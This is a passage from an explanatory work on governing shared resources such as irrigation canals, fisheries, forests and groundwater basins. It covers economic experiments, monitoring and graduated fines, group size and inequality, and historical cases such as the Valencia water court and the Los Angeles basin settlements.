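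Who players punish varies from place to place. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In Boston and Copenhagen, players seldom punished anyone who had contributed as much as they had. In Athens and Muscat they often did, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to about 6 in Athens. Players punished cooperators more often in societies with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. Since most of the players were students, the averages are weak evidence about whole populations, but they show that a power to fine does not have the same effect everywhere.

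Janssen and colleagues noted that fines in short contribution games often cost more than the extra cooperation is worth, but that longer games have produced a net benefit. Players must pay for many fines at the start, but later a believable threat can keep order at little cost. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) adds that most experiments leave each punisher to act alone. In small societies, people usually gossip first, punish together and hold back unless most of the group considers the punishment legitimate. This spreads the burden and lets the offender know what the offence was.

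### A rule from outside

Juan Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran the commons game with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. In groups of eight, the villagers each chose how much time, up to eight units, to spend harvesting in a shared forest. The group did best if everyone chose one unit, but purely self-interested players would choose six. Fourteen groups played about ten rounds without talking. Nine of them could then talk face to face before each round. The other five still could not talk, but a regulation now limited each player to one unit. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, which the researchers considered realistic for a rural area, and anyone caught over the limit paid a penalty in private.

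Although the regulation required exactly the right behaviour, villagers under it harvested more than those who had no rule but could talk, as Ostrom recounted in her Nobel lecture. This is usually interpreted as crowding out, in which a weak penalty leads people to weigh the fine against the profit and displaces the concern for others that had restrained them. The experiment gives reason for caution about outside rules that are imposed without discussion and with little enforcement. It does not show how villagers would respond to frequent inspections, or to a regulation they had debated first.

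### From the laboratory to the lake

The stakes in all these games were small. In the 10-token game, the difference between the best outcome and the self-interested one was about 25 cents per player per round, or $5 over 20 rounds. With so little money at stake, it is easy to keep a promise and also easy to take revenge. Someone who needs the next catch to repay a loan is more tempted to break a promise. On the other hand, the players were mostly strangers who would part within two hours, whereas villagers have reputations to protect and may need one another's help for decades. Cooperation in the field could therefore be either higher or lower than in the laboratory.

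The experimenters also spared the players some of the hardest work of governing a commons. No newcomer could join the eight players, so they avoided the membership problem that ruined Mawelle. The computer reported the exact total after every round and collected every fine without error. In the main token game, the players were identical, the resource declined smoothly with no threshold for collapse, and fines did not increase with each offence. The results show what talk can do once boundaries and reliable information are in place, but not whether a group could establish them.

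Field experiments provide some reassurance that the laboratory results hold elsewhere. Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom ran a commons game in eight indigenous communities in India and argued that even well-controlled laboratory findings needed testing in the field. Cárdenas ran sessions with more than 200 forest users in Colombian schoolhouses and found that talking had broadly the same effects as it did among university students.

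Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a contribution game with fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil and compared their choices in the game with how they fished. In the first round, 87 per cent contributed. Those who gave more also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape and breed, so behaviour in the game partly reflected behaviour on the lake. But the lake was still open access, so the fishers' willingness to cooperate had not been enough to produce rules for using it.

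## Why do people obey rules when nobody forces them to?

Ostrom pointed out that agreeing to a limit is easy, and that the real accomplishment is keeping to it under strong temptation. In the long-lasting commons she studied, compliance was high even though no outside authority was present enough to enforce the rules from day to day, and the people who first agreed to them had died long ago. Good character cannot fully explain this, because these communities also spent time and money catching and punishing cheats.

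### Obeying as long as others do

Ostrom took her explanation from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied taxpayers. Levi called their compliance "quasi-voluntary" because most people pay without being directly forced, but the state can force those it catches evading. She argued that people keep paying as long as they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and expect others to pay too, since they don't want to be "suckers" who pay while others evade.

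Levi thought that this sort of conditional cooperation needed coercion, whereas earlier theorists had treated it as an alternative to coercion. She reasoned that honest taxpayers trust one another more when they know that evaders face penalties. In her theory a ruler normally supplies the enforcement, but Ostrom's irrigators and herders supplied it themselves.

Ostrom made the argument in words. In symbols, a user obeys a rule when

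G < pF + qL.

Here G is the user's gain from cheating once, p is the chance that somebody notices, and F is the total penalty, including any damage to the user's reputation. L is what the user would lose if the others stopped cooperating, and q is the chance that cheating once would make them stop.

Suppose a farmer can steal water worth 10. The chance that somebody notices is 80 per cent, and the fine is 5. Orderly sharing of the canal is worth 80 to the farmer over the coming years, and the theft has a 10 per cent chance of ending this arrangement. The table shows this case and two variations.

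| Situation | Gain from stealing | Expected fine | Expected loss of cooperation | Fine needed to deter theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 10 | 4 | 8 | More than 2.5 |
| Neighbours already steal | 10 | 4 | 0 | More than 12.5 |
| Drought, with a whole crop at risk | 60 | 4 | 8 | More than 65 |

In an ordinary week, the fine of 5 is enough to deter the farmer from stealing, although it is only half of what the farmer would gain. It is too small once the neighbours have begun to steal, because the farmer has already lost their cooperation. It is also far too small in the drought.

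People's own standards matter too. Someone who has promised to take turns may feel ashamed to break the promise, which makes stealing less attractive, or may never consider stealing at all. Ostrom expected communities with strong shared norms to need less monitoring, but she also expected every group to include some people who would ignore the norms given the chance. *What is intrinsic compliance motivation*, a chapter on voluntary compliance, suggests that good conduct is less stable when it depends on monitoring and incentives than when it comes from people's own motives.

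Ostrom thought that users promise one another to follow the rules except in dire emergencies, provided that the others do the same. A farmer who knows that one bad year could force them to break a rule has good reason to reject it if the punishment for any breach is ruinous.

In some theoretical models, everyone cooperates until the first breach ends all cooperation for good, and everyone learns without effort what the others have done. Ostrom knew of no real commons that worked this way. During the depression of the 1930s, most villagers in Yamanaka, Japan, sneaked into the common forest at night and cut trees larger than the rules allowed, knowing that their neighbours did the same. According to Margaret McKean, who studied the village, they tried to take only what they desperately needed, and inspectors kept quiet because they expected the trouble to pass. The commons survived. Ostrom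 concluded that the amount of cheating a community can tolerate varies with its circumstances, and she proposed no general figure.

### Rules that make cheating easy to see

Guards are expensive, but a well-chosen rule can put the people whom cheating would harm where they can notice it. The inshore fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, had about 100 fishers, many in boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they competed for the best spots, sometimes violently, which raised their costs. Over more than a decade of trial and error, members of the local cooperative worked out a rotation, which Fikret Berkes later described. Every September all the licensed fishers drew lots for named sites, spaced so that a net at one site did not block the fish from the next. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, which gave everyone an equal chance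 at the migrating fish.

In Alanya, a fisher whose turn it was at a good site was sure to be there early, so anyone who tried to take the site would meet the person with the most reason to object. The other fishers would support the rightful holder because they wanted the same protection on their own good days. The few breaches were easy to settle in the local coffeehouse. But the rotation, like Mawelle's, did not limit the number of boats, and Ostrom rated Alanya as fragile in her final comparison.

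Irrigators near Valencia, in Spain, watch one another in a similar way. Their written rules go back at least to 1435, when 84 farmers from two canals met in a monastery to approve them. When water is moderately scarce, as it usually is, the farmers on a ditch irrigate in a fixed order. Each may take as much as the crops need but must not waste any. A farmer whose gate is closed when the water arrives has to wait for the next round, so the next in line stays near the canal and can see what the farmer ahead is doing. The farmer who is irrigating can also see if the next one tries to start early, so neither has to make a special trip to check.

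The farmers on each canal also pay ditch-riders to patrol it and elect a syndic to supervise the ditch-riders. The syndic must farm land on that canal. For centuries, syndics from seven canals have met as a water court on Thursday mornings outside the city's cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers, in front of onlookers, and decide immediately. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. In an extreme drought, the officials change the rule and give priority to the crops that need water most. This makes stealing less tempting to the farmers who would otherwise be most tempted.

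Fixed dates can also make cheating obvious. Janssen, Lee and Tyson point out in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* that some Alpine commons allow tree-cutting only at an agreed time, so anyone who cuts at another time is plainly breaking the rule. The Japanese villages that McKean studied closed their mountain commons for much of the year. During those months, a patrol did not need to measure what an intruder had taken, because nobody was supposed to be there.

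Monitoring also benefits the monitor, which makes the second-order dilemma less severe than theorists had thought. Someone who is willing to obey only if others do needs to know whether they are obeying, and can learn this even from a patrol that finds no cheats. Theorists had assumed that monitors gained nothing from such patrols. Monitors may also earn prestige or keep part of the fines.

### Why the first fine is small

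The Japanese patrols, whom the villagers called detectives, dealt with an occasional breach by demanding money and sake for themselves. The village confiscated the illegal harvest and charged a fine for the return of the offender's tools and horse. For the most serious cases, villagers could ostracise or banish someone. One detective from the village of Hirano found thirty people on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They needed poles for their vegetable trellises and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. As a penalty, they had to donate to the village school.

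The best figures on medieval fines come from Castellón, an irrigated district whose institutions were much like Valencia's. The historian Thomas Glick studied its fine books for 1443 and 1486, which record 441 and 499 fines. About two-fifths were for taking water illegally, or roughly 200 a year. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigating households each had some 25 chances a year to steal, or 25,000 in all. The recorded rate of theft was therefore 0.8 per cent. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate was still only 3.2 per cent.

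The authorised fines were high, but farmers usually paid a few pennies at most. The amount depended on the seriousness of the offence, on economic conditions and probably on what the offender could afford. The accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic the rest, so both would have profited from harsher penalties. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appeared in the book only once, but one farmer made five accusations of theft in 1486 and faced thirteen himself.

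Ostrom gave several reasons why a small fine can work. Detection stops the breach and may return what the offender took. It also shows the offender that other cheats will probably be treated the same way, which reassures someone willing to obey if others do. A heavy fine on a person with an unusual problem may cause resentment and more disobedience. The neighbour who decides on the penalty may also need the same leniency one day.

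There is also a statistical reason to punish repeat offences more harshly than first ones. Suppose that 90 farmers in 100 are honest but have a 5 per cent chance of breaking a rule in any season, while the other 10 are habitual cheats with a 50 per cent chance, and that guards catch every breach. In one season the guards can expect to catch 4.5 honest farmers and 5 cheats, so nearly half of the offenders are honest. Over two seasons, they can expect to catch only 0.2 honest farmers twice, compared with 2.5 cheats. Harsh penalties would therefore fall on far fewer honest farmers if they were reserved for second offences.

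The penalty must be able to rise because persistent cheats can destroy other people's willingness to obey. If everyone knows that a thief pays a few pennies every week and keeps stealing water, the fine becomes a low price for the water, and the neighbours have reason to doubt that their own restraint is worthwhile.

### Evidence from forests and wells

Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia for *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010). Members played a contribution game for money, stating how much they would give for each amount a partner might give. The researchers used these answers to identify conditional cooperators, who gave more when their partner gave more. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. Conditional cooperators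 also spent more time on forest patrols, which suggests that they enforced cooperation as well as practising it.

A well-run group might also attract cooperative people or teach its members to cooperate. Rustagi's later work, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, accounted for how the groups had formed and how they already differed. Groups did best when they had both formal rules and cooperative values, and neither was enough alone. This fits Levi's account, in which enforcement and willingness depend on each other.

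In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of monitoring itself in coordinated randomised trials in six countries. They compared 400 communities assigned a monitoring programme with 347 that were not assigned one. The trials covered forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and polluted urban waterways in China.

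Outside organisations or governments started the programmes, which trained and paid local monitors and shared their findings with residents. On average, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and left residents modestly more satisfied and better informed. According to Purohit's summary of the trials, the effects were largest where overuse was most severe. In five of the six countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities kept up monitoring in every quarter of the year.

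The programmes had no consistent effect on stewardship, which the researchers measured by asking about people's norms and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, so people can evidently use less of a resource without caring more about it. The programmes consisted of watching and reporting, with no common schedule of fines, and lasted only 12 to 15 months. Their results therefore support the monitoring principle but cannot show whether quasi-voluntary compliance would last for decades.

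Some of the single-country results were weak. In Costa Rica, according to Wageningen University & Research, researchers found modest, imprecisely estimated improvements in water use, water quality and satisfaction. But the programme seemed at least as cost-effective at saving groundwater as one that had encouraged households to install water-efficient technology. A separate randomised trial in Namibia, *Cooperation of the commons* (2021), evaluated four years of support for shared rangeland. Eight of thirteen measures of social and behavioural outcomes improved considerably, but the land, the cattle and household finances did not, possibly because the communities could not control grazing.

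### Rising penalties or flat ones

There is less evidence for graduated penalties than for monitoring. Cox and colleagues' case comparison linked graduated penalties to success, but a commons without them may have had flat fines or no fines at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether graduated penalties work better than flat ones. A laboratory experiment can compare two kinds of penalty directly. In a common-pool resource game, van Klingeren and Buskens found that graduated penalties were more effective than strict ones in the long term (*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, 2023). They found only partial support for the idea that penalties work better when the players choose them.

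Zosh and colleagues used a computer simulation to see which penalties would emerge under different political arrangements. When a central planner set fines but could not redistribute the money, graduated fines emerged only if the simulated users relied on similarity when making decisions. When the planner could redistribute the money, harsh fines emerged instead. When the users voted for representatives, they managed the commons fairly well without graduated fines. This last result fits poorly with Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions, because voting is the arrangement most like self-government.

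Graduated fines have no advantage if honest people never slip and guards never accuse the wrong person. Only deliberate cheats then risk a fine, and a heavy penalty for the first offence deters them without harming anyone else. Graduated fines are worse than a flat penalty at deterring someone who plans a single large theft, because that person expects to pay only the lowest fine. Small first fines therefore work best where mistakes and hardship are common, people meet repeatedly, and no single breach does much damage.

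### Where mutual watching fails

Well users cannot see how much water their neighbours are taking, whereas Alanya's fishers could see a boat in the wrong place. In the six-country trials, the weak result for uptake came from Brazil, where *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that few of the 80 communities in the programme adopted monitoring, despite careful preparation. Uptake was less likely where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate or where there were physical obstacles. In his summary, Purohit also mentions that some measuring instruments were unusable and that the partner organisations had a weak local presence.

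Higher fines are a poor substitute for visibility. If the chance of detection in the farmer's case falls from 80 to 5 per cent, and nobody else would notice the theft, the fine must exceed 200 to deter a theft worth 10. Few communities could impose such a fine without ruining somebody. Hidden cheating also leaves honest users unsure whether others are obeying, so they may stop cooperating because of a false suspicion.

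A small first fine is also useless if the first breach does irreversible harm. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, a farmer who broke a dike could save a crop at the others' expense, and the guards were as tempted as everyone else. All the adult men therefore patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended. Ostrom accepted that complete compliance is essential in such situations. The villagers could watch one another through a short emergency, but they would have to do so indefinitely if the danger were permanent.

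Monitors may also depend on the people they watch. A ditch-rider works for the farmers as a group, and most of them want protection from thieves, so one angry thief cannot easily get him fired. A guard who relies on a single powerful landowner is in a weaker position, and so is an auditor hired by the AI company under examination. Murcia, another irrigated district in Spain, reduces this danger by choosing a new water court by lot every month. The court's five syndics and two inspectors come from about 30 canal communities, so a farmer cannot know far ahead who will judge a case. A group of only four or five members is too small for such a lottery.

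## Does it matter how many users there are, and how unequal?

A group too small to choose its judges by lot can still find it easier to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* cites David Hume's example, from 1739–40, of two neighbours who own a wet meadow together. They can agree to drain it because each knows the other's mind and knows that the project will fail if either backs out. A thousand people could hardly agree on such a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others. Field researchers have since found that groups can also be too small, and that the effect of inequality depends on what the users are unequal in.

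### Why fewer users should do better

Someone who shares a resource with few others bears more of the damage from their own overuse, so they have more reason to hold back even without an agreement. Ostrom's token game, in which players divide tokens between a safe market and a commons, shows how much this matters. With n self-interested players who each put x tokens into the commons, the earlier condition becomes 18 = 0.25(n + 1)x, so each player puts in 72/(n + 1) tokens. The best total for the group is 36 tokens for any n, and the group gets 4n/(n + 1)² of the possible gain.

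| Players | Tokens from each | Total tokens | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 89% |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | 75% |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 40% |
| 20 | 3.4 | 69 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 71 | 4% |

Three players do almost twice as well as eight, although even two players put in a third more than they should.

Users can also monitor and talk to each other more easily in a small group. Three users form only three pairs that must monitor each other or settle disputes, while 100 users form 4,950.

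On the other hand, a small group has fewer people to share the work. Suppose a forest guard costs 1,000 a year and each household can spare 50. Twenty households can hire a guard for the whole year, but ten can pay for only half of it, and thieves can steal during the other half.

### A user large enough to pay alone

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to do little for their common interests, because each member receives only a small share of the benefit from their own contribution. He made an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. That member will pay if

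sV > C,

where V is the value of the good to the whole group, s is the member's share of that value and C is the whole cost.

Suppose that repairing a canal costs 300 and brings water worth 1,000. If ten farmers share the water equally, each receives 100, so none of them will pay for the repair alone. If one farmer owns 40 per cent of the irrigated land, that farmer receives water worth 400 and gains 100 even after paying for the whole repair. The others get water worth 600 for nothing. Olson described this as the exploitation of the great by the small.

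A large user will still pay only for work that benefits that user more than it costs. If a further repair costs 300 and is worth 600 to the group, the large farmer's share is 240, so the work does not get done. A second large farmer can delay even the first repair. If two farmers each own 40 per cent of the land, either would pay for that repair if necessary, but each would rather receive the 400 without paying, so both may wait while the canal silts up.

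One user acting alone will also find it harder to limit overuse than to make a repair. On Hardin's pasture, an extra cow earned its owner 100 and destroyed grass worth 200. A herder who owns 60 per cent of the animals bears 60 per cent of the damage, and so will not add a cow, because the 100 it earns is less than the 120 lost in grass. A herder with 4 per cent of the animals would lose only 8 in grass and will add one. The large herder's restraint then leaves more grass for the small herders' extra cows.

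Several users together can act as Olson's large member if they would gain from contributing even if nobody else did. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they cannot punish free riders by stopping work without harming themselves. They need a penalty that falls only on the free riders, such as cutting off their water.

### The case for middle-sized groups

The political scientist Arun Agrawal questioned the preference for small groups after studying village forest councils in Almora, a hill district in northern India. The councils' members make their own rules for using and protecting the forest. He found that moderately sized groups protected their forests better than the smallest ones, largely because they could afford more guarding.

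The most detailed evidence comes from the Wolong Nature Reserve in China. From 2001 the reserve's managers paid about 1,100 households to guard forest parcels against illegal logging, alone or in groups of up to 16. The households could not choose their parcel or partners. Each group organised its own patrols, and all its members lost part of their payment if inspectors found illegal logging that the group had not reported.

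*Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) found that households in groups of eight or nine did the most guarding, about nine days of labour a year each. Forest cover grew most, by 15.8 per cent over six years, on parcels with nine households. The study identified two opposing effects of group size. Each additional household made any one household 15 per cent more likely to skip the work. It also strengthened enforcement within the group by 10 per cent, and groups with strong enforcement had 52 per cent less free riding. Members of larger groups had more relationships to lose by shirking.

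Because the managers assigned the groups, cooperative households could not have sorted themselves into groups of nine. The assignment was not random, since distant parcels went to larger groups, but Yang and colleagues found that neither distance nor the slightly higher payments explained the pattern. The best size could still be quite different in a poorer place. This reserve was unusually well funded, and its managers paid the guards and inspected their work, so the households did not have to raise money for enforcement.

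*Forest commons and local enforcement* found almost no link between the number of users and forest degradation, but a straight-line fit can miss a relationship that rises and then falls. The best size also depends on what else the group does. In the villages Robert Wade studied in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, farmers organised irrigation by village rather than by the smaller group at each canal outlet. According to *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*, Wade thought this worked because villages already had social ties and people in authority, and could save effort by managing water and grazing together.

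Amy Poteete and Ostrom reviewed research on forest groups in several countries in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004). They too concluded that size probably has a curved relationship with at least some kinds of cooperation. They added that size may be a result of success as well as a cause, because a well-run group can attract or keep members. Researchers therefore can't separate the two effects by comparing large and small groups at a single point in time.

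### Unequal in what?

Poteete and Ostrom also attributed some of the disagreement about inequality to researchers using the same word for different things. A village may have equal farms but two hostile castes, or one rich family but a shared religion. Even a single kind of inequality can either help or hinder cooperation.

| Users differ in | How it can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | A rich user may pay for work that benefits everyone | Poor users may be unable to pay their share, or may resent the rich |
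| Position | Those first in line may need help from those behind them | Those first in line can take everything |
| Interests | People who want different things, such as firewood and fodder, may compete less | They may disagree about what to protect |
| Culture | Groups with different customs may use the resource at different times or places | Talk is harder, and gossip may not cross the divide |
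| Outside options | Someone with a wage in town can afford to take less | That person also loses less if the resource collapses |

Field results are similarly mixed. *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources*, a study of 54 forest communities in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, considers differences in wealth, social identity and interest in the forest separately. It links each to cooperation, though not in a simple or linear way, and suggests that people can cooperate without belonging to the same caste. *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001), which covers 18 forest groups in Nepal, finds that differences among members were a poor predictor of how much they did together. Good rules could overcome these differences, provided that the people who controlled rule-making stood to gain from better rules.

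Influential households can also appear to be free riding when they aren't. In Wolong, households with strong ties to local leaders spent 54 per cent less labour on guarding than households with weak ties. Yang and colleagues knew of no case where officials had ignored illegal logging as a favour. They thought these households' reputation kept loggers away from their parcels, so the parcels needed fewer patrols.

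### First in line for water

Unequal position is unusually easy to study in irrigation systems. As with Nepal's headworks, much depends on whether farmers at the head of a canal need the labour of those at the tail. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) analysed how both groups can benefit from bargaining over water and upkeep.

Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *Environmental variability and collective action*, turned the problem into a laboratory game. Five players along a canal first decide how much to spend on upkeep, then open their gates to grow a crop. If each player takes only a fifth of the water, each earns 15 tokens from the crop, for a total of 75. If everyone takes as much as they can use, the first two players earn 20 each, the third earns 19 and the last two earn nothing, for a total of 59.

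The greater loss comes in later rounds, because the canal deteriorates. Self-interested players at the tail never pay for upkeep, since they expect no water. The first three players pay a little in the second round, and only the first pays in the third. After that the canal carries no water. Anderies and colleagues calculated that such a group would earn 575 tokens over ten rounds, compared with 978 for a group that cooperated.

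Real people do better than selfish players would. For *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (2012), Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues ran a simpler version with 120 villagers and 40 students in Colombia and Thailand. They played in groups of five and could not talk. A group of selfish players would have invested nothing and earned 50 tokens a round, while a group that cooperated perfectly would have earned 104. The actual groups averaged 72 in the first ten rounds.

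The players at the head took more than an equal share, but usually left enough to keep the others investing. Janssen and colleagues called them "stationary bandits", after Olson's term for a ruler who robs the same people year after year and so has a reason to let them prosper. Players at the tail put in more, on average, than they got back. Villagers in that position still left 27 per cent of the remaining water untouched. Some explained that there are always people further downstream, or that trees and birds might need the last drops.

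The tolerance had limits. Groups invested an average of 22.55 tokens in the next round when the first player took a fifth of the water or less, but only 17.71 when the first player took half or more. In this game, 22 tokens produce 40 units of water but 17 produce only 20, so a first player who took too much could halve the next round's supply.

After ten rounds the players voted on a new rule, and 22 of the 32 groups chose to rotate the order of access. Rotation made earnings more equal but reduced the total. Players invested more when their turn at the head was coming and less when they were further back, and they took most of the water when their turn came. Rotation worked better for Alanya's fishers, who did not have to invest together to produce the fish. Irrigators who could talk might have agreed on contributions as well as turns.

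Outside the laboratory, the bargain weakens when water is short or somebody else maintains the system. In Bangladesh, Zaman, Jeuland and colleagues (2026) found that farmers' place in the sequence determines how much water they get. The gaps between farmers widen as groundwater falls and demand peaks in the rice season. Farmers quarrel over access and lose trust in the operators who supply the water.

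### Leading, free-riding and taking over

A powerful user is most likely to lead when it gains more than the work costs, has nowhere else to go and needs something from the others. The large farmer with 40 per cent of the land meets the first condition, and a head-ender who needs labour meets the last. If another user is also willing to pay, or if a good income elsewhere makes the resource less important to it, the powerful user has more reason to free-ride.

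Power over the rules creates a different danger, since a user who can change the allocation need not bargain for it. Jacoby and Mansuri (2017), in *Misgoverning the Commons*, studied canals in Pakistan's Indus Basin, where a state bureaucracy allocates the water. They used data on the land and political influence of nearly a quarter of a million irrigators to estimate lobbying power at the head and tail of each canal. Water supplies and land values fell from head to tail, and fell more steeply where the head had more lobbying power than the tail, as their model of corrupt allocation predicts. Wealthy or well-connected members can capture a village committee in the same way, which some critics regard as a flaw in the whole approach.

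Farmers at the tail end of an irrigation canal can resist a landowner only if they can withhold something the landowner needs. A landowner who can hire a crew with a mechanical digger, or persuade the government to send one, no longer needs their labour.

### When the members are few and very large

The token game can also show why an agreement among a few large users is fragile. Suppose two groups each agree to put the best total of 36 tokens into the commons. One group has three large users who put in 12 tokens each, and the other has 36 small users who put in one each. Then one user in each group secretly puts in twice their agreed amount.

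| Gain from using the commons | Three large users | Thirty-six small users |
|---|---|---|
| Each user, if all keep the agreement | 108 | 9 |
| The user who cheats | 144 | 17.5 |
| Each user who stays honest | 72 | 8.75 |
| Each user, with no agreement | 81 | About 1 |

A large user gains a third more by cheating than by staying honest, while a small user nearly doubles his or her gain, so large users are relatively less tempted. But if one of the three large users cheats, the other two are worse off than if they had never agreed, and they have no reason to continue unless they can make the cheat stop. One cheat among the 36 small users barely affects the other 35, for whom the agreement remains worthwhile.

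A few large users can therefore expect to reach an agreement and detect breaches more easily than many small users can, but they can tolerate fewer breaches. If the first breach already leaves the other members worse off for complying, a small first fine may not help. Those members also have few allies to help them impose a larger fine, especially if the strongest member is the one cheating.

The predicted effect of inequality depends on what the group needs. If it needs something shared, such as monitoring equipment, one large member may pay for it under Olson's condition. If it needs everyone to hold back, that member can set an example but cannot make up for a rival's overuse. Sometimes the least careful member's work limits everyone's protection, as when neighbours each maintain a stretch of the same dike. The richest neighbour gains nothing by building higher than the rest, and would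 do better to help the poorest one raise the lowest stretch.

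## Do self-governed commons really do without the state?

Users of a commons who cannot settle a matter among themselves may turn to a court or a government. Two of Elinor Ostrom's eight principles, a recognised right to organise and nested enterprises (local groups inside larger ones), concern bodies above the local group, and her fullest American example needed lawsuits and a new state law. Many people nonetheless know her work for the idea that commons can do without the state. *Contracting and the Commons*, a chapter on her research, quotes the Nobel Prize website, which credits her with showing that local commons can succeed "without any regulation by central authorities or privatization".

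### Nine irrigation groups and one dam

Farmers in Ilocos Norte, in the northern Philippines, irrigate their fields through cooperative societies called zanjeras. ICAS's *The Zanjeras of Ilocos* traces them to a blend of Spanish irrigation methods and local exchanges of water for land. According to the Inquirer's *The ‘zanjeras’ of Ilocos Norte*, farmers built and run them with hardly any government help.

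Ostrom drew on Robert Siy's study of nine zanjeras that share a dam across the Bacarra-Vintar River. The dam is 100 metres long and made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season, in some years three or four times. Rebuilding it takes several hundred people about a week. The largest zanjera had only 73 members, so none could rebuild the dam alone.

Each level of the federation does work suited to its size. Teams of five to ten farmers look after the small canals. Each zanjera elects its own officers and manages its money. The heads of all nine zanjeras sit on the federation's board, which decides when to rebuild the dam. Seven teams then each build a section matched to their numbers and the difficulty of the riverbed, and they can see at once if another team is falling behind. In 1980 each working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and missed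 only about two.

Siy showed that a different division of the water could raise harvests downstream without lowering them upstream. But the existing shares roughly match what each zanjera contributes in labour and materials, and no farmer in his survey complained that they were unfair.

The state forms another layer of governance. In 1976 a new water code allowed only individuals and legal persons to hold water rights, so the federation incorporated as a private company in 1978. Although the government did none of the digging, it decided who could have a secure claim to the river.

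### The pumping race under Los Angeles

The groundwater basins under Los Angeles provide cheap water and free storage. If users pump out more than nature replaces, the sand and gravel can compact and hold less water. Near the coast, seawater also seeps in.

California's groundwater law encouraged a pumping race. Landowners could use the water beneath their land, while cities and water companies could pump any surplus. If the cities and companies openly took more than the surplus for five years, they could gain rights superior to the landowners'. But nobody knew how large the surplus was until a court investigated, so landowners risked losing their case if they sued too early and losing their priority if they waited too long. Lawyers therefore advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

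In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much water as all the other users combined. From 1914 to 1923 it acted much like the large member in Mancur Olson's theory of groups, who provides a shared good even though others benefit too. The city captured floodwater and let it sink into the ground, where others could also pump it. By the 1930s it was no longer willing to bear the burden for the other users. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut in pumping, failed, and sued them in 1937.

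The court asked state engineers to investigate. Their draft report, completed in 1943, put pumping at 29,400 acre-feet a year and the sustainable supply at 21,900. (An acre-foot would cover an acre with water one foot deep.) All the parties now had the same figures. The lawsuit also meant that if they failed to agree, a judge would decide who had to cut back, whereas before the pumping race would have continued. Nobody could be sure how the judge would rule. Ostrom illustrated the choice with rounded figures, in acre-feet a year.

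| Outcome | Landowners | Cities and water companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge favours the cities and companies | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 8,800 | 13,200 |

If the two rulings were equally likely, the cities and companies would get an average of 14,000 from a trial, slightly more than from an equal cut. But settling spared them a long, expensive trial and the risk of losing 8,000. Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut by the same percentage, and one more soon joined. In 1944 the judge made the agreement binding on everyone, including the company that still refused.

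### Five hundred pumpers and the sea

The West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case. Three users started a lawsuit there in 1945 that named about 500 parties. Seawater threatened users near the shore long before it would reach those inland. The users formed an association that paid for engineering studies and sent its members a weekly newsletter.

The state's investigators found that the basin could supply 30,000 acre-feet a year, but by 1952 users were pumping 90,000. A two-thirds cut would have left many water suppliers unable to serve their customers. The association's engineers thought a cut of 25 to 30 per cent was bearable, so its negotiators wrote a contract based on that figure. The contract would bind nobody until the holders of 80 per cent of the rights had signed it and the court had approved it, so nobody risked cutting back alone. By November 1954 enough rights holders had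 signed.

The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign the contract and kept pumping cheap groundwater while others paid for more imported water. Because it had not signed, Hawthorne was not bound until the court's final judgment in 1961. It appealed, lost and reduced its pumping. The litigation cost about $3 million, while replacing the basin's storage would have cost about $3 billion. The neighbouring Central Basin learned from this experience and reached its own settlement in about four years, at a cost of $450,000.

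The West Basin settlement still allowed users to pump about twice the natural supply. Users from both basins worked with other water agencies to help draft a law allowing a new kind of public district, and the legislature passed it in 1955. Four years later, local voters approved a district for the two basins by four to one. The district taxes pumping and spends the money on refilling the basins and keeping seawater out.

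A court-appointed official called a watermaster checks the meters and publishes how much water each user pumps every year. When the Moneta Water Company repeatedly took more than its share, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of the annual report, and the company soon complied. The watermaster tries to stay neutral and leaves lawsuits to the users, any of whom can take a cheat to court. The table shows how the users and public bodies divided the work.

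| Task | What the users did | What they needed public bodies for |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Paid for studies and shared the results | An investigation with a court's authority behind it |
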